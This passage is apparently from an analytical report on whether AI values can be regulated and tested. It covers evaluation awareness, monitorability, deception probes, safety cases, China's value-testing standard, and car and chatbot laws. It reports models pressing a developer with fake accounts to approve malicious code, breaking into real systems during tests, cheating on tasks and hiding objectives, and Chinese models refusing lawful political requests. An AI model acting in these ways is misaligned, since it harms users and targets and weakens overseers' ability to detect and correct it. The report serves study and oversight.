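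The effect on behaviour is much harder to measure. In an AISI test, an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is due to better training or awareness of being evaluated. Either would produce the same good results, so the results cannot show which explanation is correct.

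Believing that a situation is a test might also make a model behave worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. The evaluators had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left them connected to the internet. A model could reasonably attack a target it believes to be fictional, so its behaviour in such a test may be weak evidence of how it would treat a target it knew to be real.

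Comparing tests with real use requires monitoring that use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that this is getting more difficult with newer models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind the report, adds that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than AISI expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out.

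An evaluator can still tell a bad model from a better one by testing for a tendency. For example, one AI agent might cheat on 500 of 1,000 tasks, while another cheats on 8 of the same tasks.

Cheating on 500 of 1,000 test tasks is strong evidence of a bad tendency, since an agent that cheats that often is not hiding it well. Cheating on 8 of 1,000 is harder to interpret. The agent may rarely cheat on any task, or it may cheat more often on tasks unlike those in the test. Even if the 0.8% rate holds in ordinary work, the agent would cheat 8,000 times in a million tasks.

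### The audit gap

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that lawmakers are relying on tests for more than tests can show. It ranks levels of access to a model, from seeing only its outputs, to seeing documents, to seeing its internal workings. For each law, it compares the access an outsider would need to check the safety claims with the access independent evaluators normally get, and calls the shortfall the "audit gap".

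Seth and Sankarapu apply this comparison to 21 laws, voluntary frameworks and other policy documents, and discuss seven in detail. None of the seven gives evaluators enough access to check all its claims. California's SB 53 does worst because it covers catastrophic risk, and outsiders lack the deep access needed to verify claims about it. Article 55 of the EU AI Act is in the middle, since special access arrangements could close its gap. Singapore's AI Verify testing scheme does best because many of its claims are narrow enough to test from the outside.

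These ratings are rough. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 documents against the original text, and the ratings partly depend on their view of what access an outsider should be able to get.

Seth and Sankarapu's title also overstates what the laws demand. Article 55 requires a developer to assess and reduce risks, and SB 53 requires it to publish a plan and follow it. Neither requires proof that a model has no hidden objective, so a developer can comply with both without anyone knowing whether its model has one. They accept that a company may satisfy a statute even if nobody can verify the underlying claim. The danger is that a minister, a customer or a judge will treat compliance as proof of safety.

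If a statute required AI systems to be aligned with human values, developers would have to show something that neither they nor the regulator knew how to check.

The opposing argument is that regulators have never needed certainty. Aviation and medical-device authorities approve products based on tests and reasoned arguments that the remaining risk is small, and AI regulators could do the same. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers understand fairly well how aircraft and medical devices fail, and that physics and chemistry limit the conditions those products will face, whereas frontier models have no comparable limits.

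But Seth and Sankarapu agree that tests are enough for narrower claims, such as limits on bias or the presence of a particular ability. For example, an official could test the crisis-hotline rule described earlier by sending 3,000 varied messages about self-harm. If every reply mentions a hotline, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. The official can then check a sample of real conversations in case the chatbot behaves differently when tested. Regulators can also set a numerical pass mark for claims like this, as China does for chatbots' answers on political subjects.

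A law can therefore require many specific good behaviours and enforce them with tests, but even passing many such tests would not show how the model behaves in situations the rules do not cover.

### Evidence from inside the model

Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to supplement tests with interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to recognise patterns in these numbers that accompany a particular behaviour, such as deception.

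Experimental results are encouraging. In one study that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged only 1% of honest ones. In another, several teams competed to discover a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. The teams with interpretability tools did clearly better than a team without access to the model's data.

Even with a 1% false-alarm rate, a probe's flag would by itself be poor evidence of a legal violation if deception is rare. Suppose 100 of a model's next million answers are deceptive. A probe with these error rates would catch at least 95 of them but would also flag about 10,000 honest answers, so only about one flag in a hundred would be correct. The flags would still be good enough for choosing which answers to investigate.

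Researchers need known examples of deception to train the probes, and they usually set these up themselves. A probe that works on these artificial cases may not work on objectives that a model developed on its own and successfully hid, and nobody has a labelled collection of those.

A legal duty could make the evidence less reliable still. A developer that had to pass a probe test could train its model until the probe gave the right reading, without changing the behaviour that the probe is supposed to track. Seth and Sankarapu recognise this risk and propose a pilot that combines three kinds of evidence for one narrow claim, such as that a model refuses detailed help with biological weapons:

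- a probe that detects when a request falls under the claim
- an experiment that disables the parts of the model thought to cause refusals, to see whether the refusals stop
- a comparison of the model before and after safety training

An outside evaluator would repeat all of this on secure hardware, within a fixed computing budget, and publish the result whatever it was. Seth and Sankarapu think that the probes and smaller versions of the disabling experiment are already feasible for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that the full set is not yet practical for the largest models. They say that if the pilot fails, governments should ask developers to support narrower claims.

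Even a successful pilot would support a claim about refusals but not settle whether the model has hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu themselves say that interpretability is not yet mature enough to close the audit gap on its own.

### Assessors inside the company

An evaluator who works inside a developer can gather evidence that does not depend on how the model answers test questions, such as training environments, logs of agents doing the company's ordinary work, and interviews with staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of evaluation an embedded assessment and points out that regulators already use on-site inspection in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

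AI companies have only begun to let outside researchers investigate their internal systems. In March 2026 an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating a break-in at Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Neither exercise covered how a company trains values into a model.

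Assessors can also work across several companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risks from misaligned agents inside those companies.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team, along with company computers and office space. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), an article on a Japanese news site.

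Preparing for outside scrutiny can itself reveal problems. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test transcripts for unauthorised break-ins and found three incidents. While collecting material for METR, it came across transcripts that the search had missed, and then discovered a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

The main weakness so far is that a company can withhold the evidence behind an assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an example, although it concerns the speed of AI research rather than the values of models. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and say whether they relied on redacted material, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

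The public therefore had to trust METR's judgement. A government assessor could see the same evidence in confidence, as bank examiners do, and a regulator could act on it without publishing it. For now, the company decides whether to give assessors access. Charnock and colleagues want continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and only a narrow right for the company to redact them. They also want assessors to examine a model's alignment throughout its life, including during training.

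### Stated assumptions, safety cases and the burden of proof

If the evidence remains incomplete, the law can at least decide who must deal with the uncertainty. Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify them to outside experts. A developer that could not do this for a high-risk system would have to stop development, even if its model had passed every test.

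A safety case goes further. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain adopted this approach for offshore oil after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator must explain why its installation is safe, and may not run it until the regulator has accepted the case.

AI developers have begun to write similar arguments voluntarily. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions was very low but not fully negligible. METR (2026) reviewed a later report on Claude Opus 4.6. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that by August 2026 Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low" because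 of recent security incidents.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that month, sets out its argument as a series of numbered claims. One is that severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour pervasively, and that the company does not know about, is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support it:

- experience with earlier models
- experiments with training deliberately designed to produce misalignment
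- an analysis of how Anthropic trained these particular models
- the results of its alignment tests

Anthropic says that each line of evidence, taken alone, makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion, but only if they would not all be wrong for the same reason, and evaluation awareness could be such a reason. If earlier models also recognised their tests, both the company's good experience with them and the new models' good test results are less reassuring. The report lists evaluation awareness among its limitations, which is the kind of openness Barnett and Thiergart want.

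In October, METR published its review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, rather than because of the quality of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

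METR wrote this review before its staff received their wider access, and described it as relatively lightweight. The review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Some examples in the internal version made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who read only the public version would probably have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

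Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk about auditing AI companies' safety claims. Companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Developers report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has improved a model's values or only taught it to do well on the benchmarks.

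Even so, a legislature can change the outcome without waiting for better methods, by changing who has to prove what. In the earlier example, the evaluators still think there is a 10% chance of a hidden objective after an uninformative test. On that evidence, the regulator could not block the release if it had to show that the model is probably dangerous, but it could if the developer had to show that the chance of a hidden objective is below 1%.

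A legal duty to rule out misalignment with confidence would in practice ban new frontier models. On METR's assessment, Anthropic could not have met such a duty, and there is little reason to think its competitors could have. A duty to show that the risk of catastrophe is low would be easier to meet, because a developer could point to the limits of what its model can do. That argument will weaken as models become more capable, and developers will then need much better evidence about their models' values.

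## How China turns political values into test scores

China already regulates the values in AI systems' answers by law, and it tests for compliance. Regulators check how often a model's answers contain forbidden kinds of content, which a test can measure, rather than trying to discover the model's hidden objectives.

### From a political slogan to 31 risks

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires these services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values". The Communist Party's official list has twelve values, including democracy, harmony, justice, patriotism and friendliness.

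An engineer would struggle to test whether a chatbot upholds harmony. Article 4 makes testing easier by also listing content that the law prohibits, such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system.

The April 2023 draft said that AI-generated content "should embody core socialist values", according to Hong Kong Free Press' *China seeks to regulate AI technology demands content reflect core socialist values* (2023). The final version, issued that July, was milder. It required companies to take effective measures towards such goals, but not to meet them in every case, according to The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to core values of socialism*. It also dropped a threatened fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000).

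A national standard supplies the detail. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), usually known by its number, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It lists 31 risks in five groups. The group for violations of core socialist values has eight entries:

- inciting people to subvert the state or the socialist system
- endangering national security or harming the country's image
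- inciting separatism or undermining unity and social stability
- promoting terrorism or extremism
- promoting ethnic hatred
- promoting violence, obscenity or pornography
- spreading false and harmful information
- anything else that laws and regulations prohibit

The other groups cover nine kinds of discrimination, five commercial violations, seven violations of other people's rights, and two failures of accuracy or usefulness in sensitive services such as medicine.

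Little in the list was new to Chinese internet companies. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* said the prohibitions in an earlier draft generally matched existing rules for online content. The drafters made the values testable by replacing them with censorship rules that companies already knew how to apply, and none of the eight entries tests whether an answer is just, democratic or friendly.

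### The test and its pass mark

The standard's method requires three banks of test questions, which the developer must update at least once a month. The largest bank tests whether the model's answers contain any of the 31 risks. It needs at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks in the values and discrimination groups, and at least 20 for each of the other 14. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, but the bank must contain at least 2,000, so the developer can decide how to distribute the other 870.

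Another bank contains questions the model should refuse. The last contains questions it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health. This bank stops a developer from passing with a model that refuses everything political.

An assessor then draws random samples from the banks.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Sum of the minimums per topic | Smallest sample | Pass mark | Failures allowed in that sample |
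|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,130 | 1,000 for a manual check and 1,000 for a software check | At least 90% acceptable in each check | 100 in each check |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | 340 | 300 | At least 95% refused | 15 |
| Questions to answer | 500 | 260 | 300 | At most 5% refused | 15 |

The 90% mark is in the main text of the standard. The 95% and 5% marks appear only in an appendix of reference methods.

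The 90% pass mark applies to questions about risky subjects, while most people ask a chatbot about homework or recipes, so it does not mean that one answer in ten may be illegal in ordinary use. The mark also applies to the model's output before any filtering. Providers can add filters afterwards, which may be one reason the drafters accepted 90%.

Because the mark is an average over all 31 risks, a model can do very badly on a few of them and still pass. Suppose a developer builds a bank of 2,000 questions, with the minimum of 50 for each of the eight values risks. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 200 questions on values, or 25 for each risk. If a model failed all of the roughly 75 questions on three of those risks, including incitement to subvert the state, but answered everything else acceptably, it would pass with about 92.5%.

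The refusal test would probably catch that model, but it has the same weakness on a smaller scale. If a bank of 500 questions has the minimum of 20 on a particular risk, a sample of 300 would contain about 12 of them. A model that answered all 12 and refused every other question would usually stay within the limit of 15. A separate pass mark for each risk would close this gap, but each risk would need a larger sample for the result to be reliable.

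The software check also depends on how well the software recognises bad answers. Shanghai launched a public testing platform in September 2026 that judges violations with at least 95% accuracy, according to 上海经信委's *上海市信息安全测评认证中心发布全国首个生成式人工智能安全测试公共服务平台* (2026). Suppose such a tool misjudges 5% of bad answers and 5% of good ones, and a model gives 80 bad answers in 1,000. The tool would flag 76 of the bad answers, but it would also wrongly flag 46 of the 920 good ones. The model would fail with a measured score of 87.8%, even though its true score is 92%.

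### Duties during data collection and training

The same standard also regulates training data. Before collecting data from a source, such as a website, a company must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", which mainly means content with any of the first 29 risks, the company may not collect data from that source. The company must sample the data again after collection, and may not train on a source that exceeds 5%.

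The company must then filter all the data before training. An assessor then checks at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software checks at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must pass. If a company uses foreign data, it must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, but the standard gives no ratio.

Annotators, the people who label training examples, must be taught the relevant law and pass an assessment. They cannot review their own labels, and a reviewer must approve every example that developers use to make the model safer.

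During training, developers must use the safety of the model's output as one of the main measures of its quality. The standard suggests fine-tuning the model on safety examples, or using a bank of risky questions to improve it and then testing it again.

This duty applies in the design phase and comes close to requiring developers to align the model with the state's list, but it is much vaguer than the data rules. The developer chooses the technical measures, and the assessor reads its plans, training records and test results to check that it took some. The rules for the question banks don't forbid developers from training on questions that later appear in the test. A model could therefore learn the expected answers without behaving any better on new questions, although the monthly updates should make this harder.

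Developers must also inspect their models regularly for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. This is the closest the standard comes to addressing hidden objectives. The assessor checks that the developer has a method for finding backdoors and records of using it, but this does not show that the method works.

The Interim Measures themselves impose some design-phase duties. Article 4 requires effective measures against discrimination during algorithm design, data selection and training. Article 8 requires clear labelling rules and spot checks. The standard makes these duties more specific.

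### How filing gives the standard its force

GB/T marks a recommended standard, which companies do not normally have to follow. But Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires any service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the government. The standard's introduction says it supports this filing. Its forerunner from February 2024, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, told companies to follow its assessment method when filing and to submit the results. A company that ignores the recommended method would therefore struggle to get its service approved.

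By November 2025, 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had completed the registration required before public launch, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, also tests models itself. Davies's *Communist AI?* summarises a 2024 Financial Times report that officials were questioning models about political topics and President Xi Jinping. One company told the newspaper that its model failed the first round for unclear reasons and passed after some "guessing and adjusting".

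Local authorities have since built their own testing tools. A government-backed laboratory in Guangdong province has a test set on the scale of a million questions, as 深圳新闻网's *把安全优势转化为产业发展动能！联合实验室成果发布会举行* (2026) reports. Companies can test their own models with the system, and it is also used for filing checks and inspections after release. An outside test is a useful safeguard against developers writing easy tests for themselves. Guangdong alone had registered 195 services by September 2026.

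After release, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model (for example, by training it further) and report the matter. Inspectors can require the provider to explain its training data, labelling rules and algorithm. Penalties come mainly from other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those laws set no penalty, officials can warn the provider or order corrections, and they can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

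The public record of enforcement is thin. From April to July 2025 the CAC ran a campaign against the misuse of AI. According to its account, quoted by Pan and Xu in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), the developer Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources and adopted strict rules for collecting web data. Other companies, including 360, improved their systems for blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content. The regulator evidently got companies to change their data as well as their filters before GB/T 45654-2025 took effect. But the evidence is self-reported, and the quoted passages don't measure how the models' answers changed.

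Leading Chinese AI companies rarely publish safety test results. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine of these companies had released since 2021 and found published results for only 31, nine of them at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Companies may have tested the others privately, and the filing system gives them a reason to. But the public cannot see whether a model passed with 91% or 99%, or which risks it failed on.

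### How Chinese models answer political questions

In an independent test, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, many about people and events that the government has censored, and repeated each question in 100 conversations. When they asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused about 60% of the time, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The highest refusal rate for a model from outside China was 2.8%.

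Some of the answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

The results are consistent with regulation having an effect. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller on less sensitive questions, and the version of ChatGLM that Pan and Xu tested came out before the Interim Measures took effect. But one early model is weak evidence, and Pan and Xu say their study cannot establish that regulation caused the refusals.

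*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared how models responded to requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity when only the place names and the name of the government changed. Four Chinese models, tested in English, refused 86% of the requests about China, 24% of those about a foreign country and 28.5% of those about an invented place. In one case Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, gave detailed help with organising a petition in Canada, but refused to help with the same petition in China and pointed the user to official channels.

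The models were also more likely to refuse requests that involved organising people, even in support of a government. They refused 54% of requests to mobilise people in support of a government, compared with 24% of requests to express support. This resembles Chinese censorship of social media, which earlier research found targets collective action more than criticism.

But the models also refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without trying to organise anyone. Yet when Liu and colleagues asked them to classify requests instead of helping with them, three of the four models correctly identified 95% of the criticism as not trying to organise anyone. The fourth, ByteDance's Doubao, refused even to classify most of the requests about organising in China.

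Chinese regulation cannot be the whole explanation, because American models also refused requests about China more often than requests about a foreign country (23% compared with none). Liu and colleagues suggest several possible causes of the Chinese models' excessive caution, including training data and safety training on other subjects that affects these answers too. Developers may also be unsure what the rules forbid and fear the consequences of allowing too much.

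The standard puts some limit on this caution. Models must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously designed to produce illegal content, but they must answer all others. Asking who Liu Xiaobo was seems to fall into neither category. But developers write the bank of questions that their own models should answer, so they can leave out the difficult ones. The penalties also encourage caution, because illegal content can lead to the suspension of a service, while the Interim Measures contain no comparable sanction for a needless refusal in ordinary use.

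A test that counts only refusals would also miss deflections, such as a heavily qualified reply or a referral to official channels, and treat them as answers. Deflections made up 23% of the models' responses to political requests in Chinese, compared with 2% in English.

### What the list gains and loses

The list makes the duty enforceable. A developer in China knows the headings its model will be tested on, the minimum size of the test and the score it needs. The European and American laws on frontier models specify none of these. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei's cloud business helped draft the Chinese standard. 深圳新闻网 reported from a ceremony where a Shenzhen company that had just registered its model received its certificate. A manager at the company said that filing reduced the risk and cost of market decisions.

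Developers cannot be completely certain what they must block. "Harming the national image" can cover a great deal, and the last of the eight values risks includes anything else the law prohibits. The company that passed by guessing had the February 2024 requirements but still did not know why its model had failed. A developer in that position has good reason to block more than the list requires.

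The translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology who put the Standardization Administration of China's text into English doubt that its more stringent measures are enforceable, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and update their models so quickly. This doubt applies much more to the duties on data and training than to the output test. With suitable software, an official can put 1,000 questions to a new model in an afternoon. Checking where billions of training documents came from is much slower, and the inspector depends mostly on the company's own records.

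The main drawback is that the score no longer measures the values in Article 4. A model can pass without showing concern for justice or friendliness, as long as it avoids forbidden content and does not refuse too much. The Chinese government may accept this, since it most wants to enforce the prohibitions. A legislature that cared about the positive values would have to write tests for them, and would soon face the same disagreements that arise over the meaning of fairness.

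A list of prohibitions also misses a model's general slant. *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026) found that commercial models answered the same questions about China's leaders and institutions more positively in Chinese than in English. The study links this to state control of the media, whose output ends up in training data. A flattering answer about a leader contains none of the eight values risks, so the test would not count it as a failure.

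The 31 risks also don't cover a model that deceives its developer or escapes human control. TC260, the committee that administers the standard, does warn in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) that AI's ability to improve itself might outrun human control. The previous version listed ultimate human control and value alignment among its principles for trustworthy AI, according to China Daily. But a company that files a chatbot under the standard does not have to pass a test of either principle.

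On 13 July 2026, a research centre under China's industry ministry began recruiting companies and experts to help build a new official AI safety benchmark. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that it will assess models on content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Since value alignment is listed separately from content safety, the centre apparently intends to measure more than whether models produce forbidden content.

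It has not yet said what that is, at least in the published reports. The plan covers 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in GB/T 45654-2025, a standard the centre helped draft. If the plan reuses the standard's list, a high value-alignment score may again mean little more than that a model avoids what the state forbids.

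## Rules that prescribe behaviour in Europe and the United States

European and American legislators have prescribed how particular kinds of AI systems must behave, including driverless cars, chatbots that children use, and language models that the US government buys. Some of these rules are precise enough for an engineer to program, while others require something as broad as neutrality. No European or American law gives AI developers a general list of values to test against, whereas China's standard does.

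### Germany's rule for unavoidable accidents

In 2021 Germany amended its Road Traffic Act to allow cars to drive themselves in approved areas with nobody at the wheel. Kleemann and Arzt (2021), in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland*, describe the amendment as the government's attempt to take the legal lead in vehicle automation.

Section 1e requires every such car to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If some harm is unavoidable, the system must consider the importance of what is at risk and give human life the highest priority. If the car cannot avoid endangering one person or another, the system may not weigh them by personal characteristics.

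If a self-driving car cannot stop in time and can only steer into an empty van or a cyclist, it must choose the van, however expensive the van is. If it can only steer towards a child or an elderly man, its designers must not program it to prefer either because of age.

German law had largely settled this value before the legislature wrote the rule. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent passengers to save people on the ground. In 2017 a government ethics commission on automated driving rejected any distinction between potential victims by age, sex, or physical or mental condition.

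Section 1e does not settle whether a car may steer towards one person to spare five. The ethics commission thought that programming cars to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable, but the legislature did not write this into the rule.

To get an operating permit, the manufacturer applies to the Federal Motor Transport Authority. The manufacturer describes the system, assesses its risks and makes a binding declaration that the car meets section 1e. A separate authority approves the area where the car will drive.

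Officials can test braking and swerving on a track or in simulation. Road tests provide very little evidence of whether a car obeys the ban on weighing people against each other, because it may drive for years without having to choose between two people. An inspector would learn more from the design, because software that never estimates a pedestrian's age cannot use such an estimate to decide whom to hit.

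This check is harder if a single neural network turns camera images directly into steering, because the network might respond to signs of age even though no engineer programmed it to. In that case, an inspector could run the same simulated accident thousands of times, changing only the pedestrian. Liu and colleagues used the same method on chatbots, changing only the country in a political request.

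Section 1e would probably not cover a car whose cameras detect children less reliably than adults. The car would endanger children more, but nobody would have designed it to give them less weight. The general duty to reduce harm might cover such a car.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a "self-driving test" rather than ranking potential victims. According to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), a vehicle passes if its maker designed or adapted it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, so the Act accepts that a self-driving car will sometimes break the law.

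The transport secretary applies the test using a statement of safety principles. The government must write these principles so that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and British roads become safer overall.

The standard of a competent and careful driver comes from the law on human drivers. A person whose driving falls below it commits careless driving, and courts have applied it to individual manoeuvres for decades. But an official who authorises a self-driving car has to judge millions of future journeys, and so needs to know what rate of failure is acceptable.

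About one person dies for every 200 million miles driven in Britain. By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would have to cover about 600 million miles without a death before anyone could be 95% confident that it was no worse than this average. Because the average includes drunk, tired and speeding drivers, a careful and competent driver must do better, and proving that a machine matches such a driver would take even more miles. Regulators will have to rely partly on more common events, such as minor collisions and near misses, and on simulation.

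The UK government is still defining the standard. In the summer of 2025 it asked for evidence on how to describe the standard and measure performance, and in 2026 it consulted on a draft. According to its *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*, it will consult further so that secondary legislation can be in place by the second half of 2027.

The framework in the UK government's *Automated Vehicles* consultation includes powers to monitor safety data and enforce compliance after a vehicle is authorised, as well as independent investigation of incidents. A broad standard is easier to enforce for vehicles, which can be compared with human drivers and whose crashes are visible. It is harder to enforce for chatbots, because their failures happen in private conversations and there is no agreed standard of careful and competent behaviour for them.

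### The chatbot bill that California's governor vetoed

On 13 October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed one bill on companion chatbots and vetoed another. The one he signed, SB 243, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. The definition can include general-purpose chatbots.

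The law reproduced in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025) requires operators to tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, and to have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and must take "reasonable measures" against sexually explicit images and suggestions. An injured person can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

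Most of these duties are easy to check. For example, an official can register as a fifteen-year-old, chat for three hours and see whether a reminder appears.

The vetoed bill, AB 1064, was much stricter. It would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to children unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of:

- encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating
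- offering unsupervised mental health therapy, or discouraging a child from seeking help
- encouraging a child to harm others or break the law
- erotic or sexually explicit interactions
- putting validation of the child's beliefs or wishes above factual accuracy or the child's safety
- putting engagement ahead of these safeguards

Newsom called the interactions the bill targeted "abhorrent" in his veto message, which the California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reprints. But he thought the bill's restrictions were so broad that they might unintentionally ban minors entirely from the products it covered, and he wanted teenagers to learn how to use AI safely.

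Industry opponents had made a similar argument with examples. A chatbot with no information about a teenager's eating disorder might encourage it by giving weight-loss tips that help most teenagers. A seven-year-old might ask whether Santa is real, and a rule against putting a child's beliefs above factual accuracy, applied literally, would require an unkind answer.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the bill's author, replied in Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) that its limits were narrow, because it targeted the most harmful features of chatbots and would still have allowed educational tools. In Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025), the bill's sponsor blamed the veto on a multimillion-dollar lobbying campaign.

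The list was fairly short, as the bill's supporters said. The bigger problem was the bill's standard, which a chatbot failed if it was foreseeably capable of a listed harm. Suppose a chatbot encourages disordered eating in one conversation in a million and has five million conversations with children each month. Its operator can foresee about five failures a month, so the chatbot is foreseeably capable of the harm. No company could show that a current language model will never fail in this way.

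A court might have read "foreseeably" to cover only failures that are likely in ordinary use. But a company would have had to decide whether to offer its chatbot to children before it knew how courts would read the word, and excluding children would have been legally safer.

### What California enacted in 2026

Common Sense Media then worked with OpenAI on a ballot measure to regulate chatbots. Child-safety and civil society groups objected to its content and to bypassing the legislature, and the two organisations put it on hold. Two bills took up parts of the proposal, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026).

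Newsom signed one of them, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. It is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported it.

The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, lists 14 behaviours, more than AB 1064 did. They include encouraging self-harm, simulating romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious, discouraging breaks, encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support, and telling a child to hide their use of it. But an operator only has to take "reasonable measures" to prevent these behaviours, so a chatbot that fails once in a million conversations can still be legal if its operator has taken such measures.

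The law combines this flexible standard with specific default settings that only a parent can change. A child can chat for no more than one hour at a time and two hours a day. Push notifications are off, and the chatbot does not carry over information from earlier conversations, with some exceptions for older teenagers. An inspector can check most of these settings quickly.

Flattery was the hardest behaviour to define. The June version of the bill prohibited "excessively sycophantic" responses, defined as those that served to increase engagement and were likely to impair the user's autonomy. Industry groups called the definition subjective, and one group representing startups said it was too vague to comply with. The final law instead prohibits "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context".

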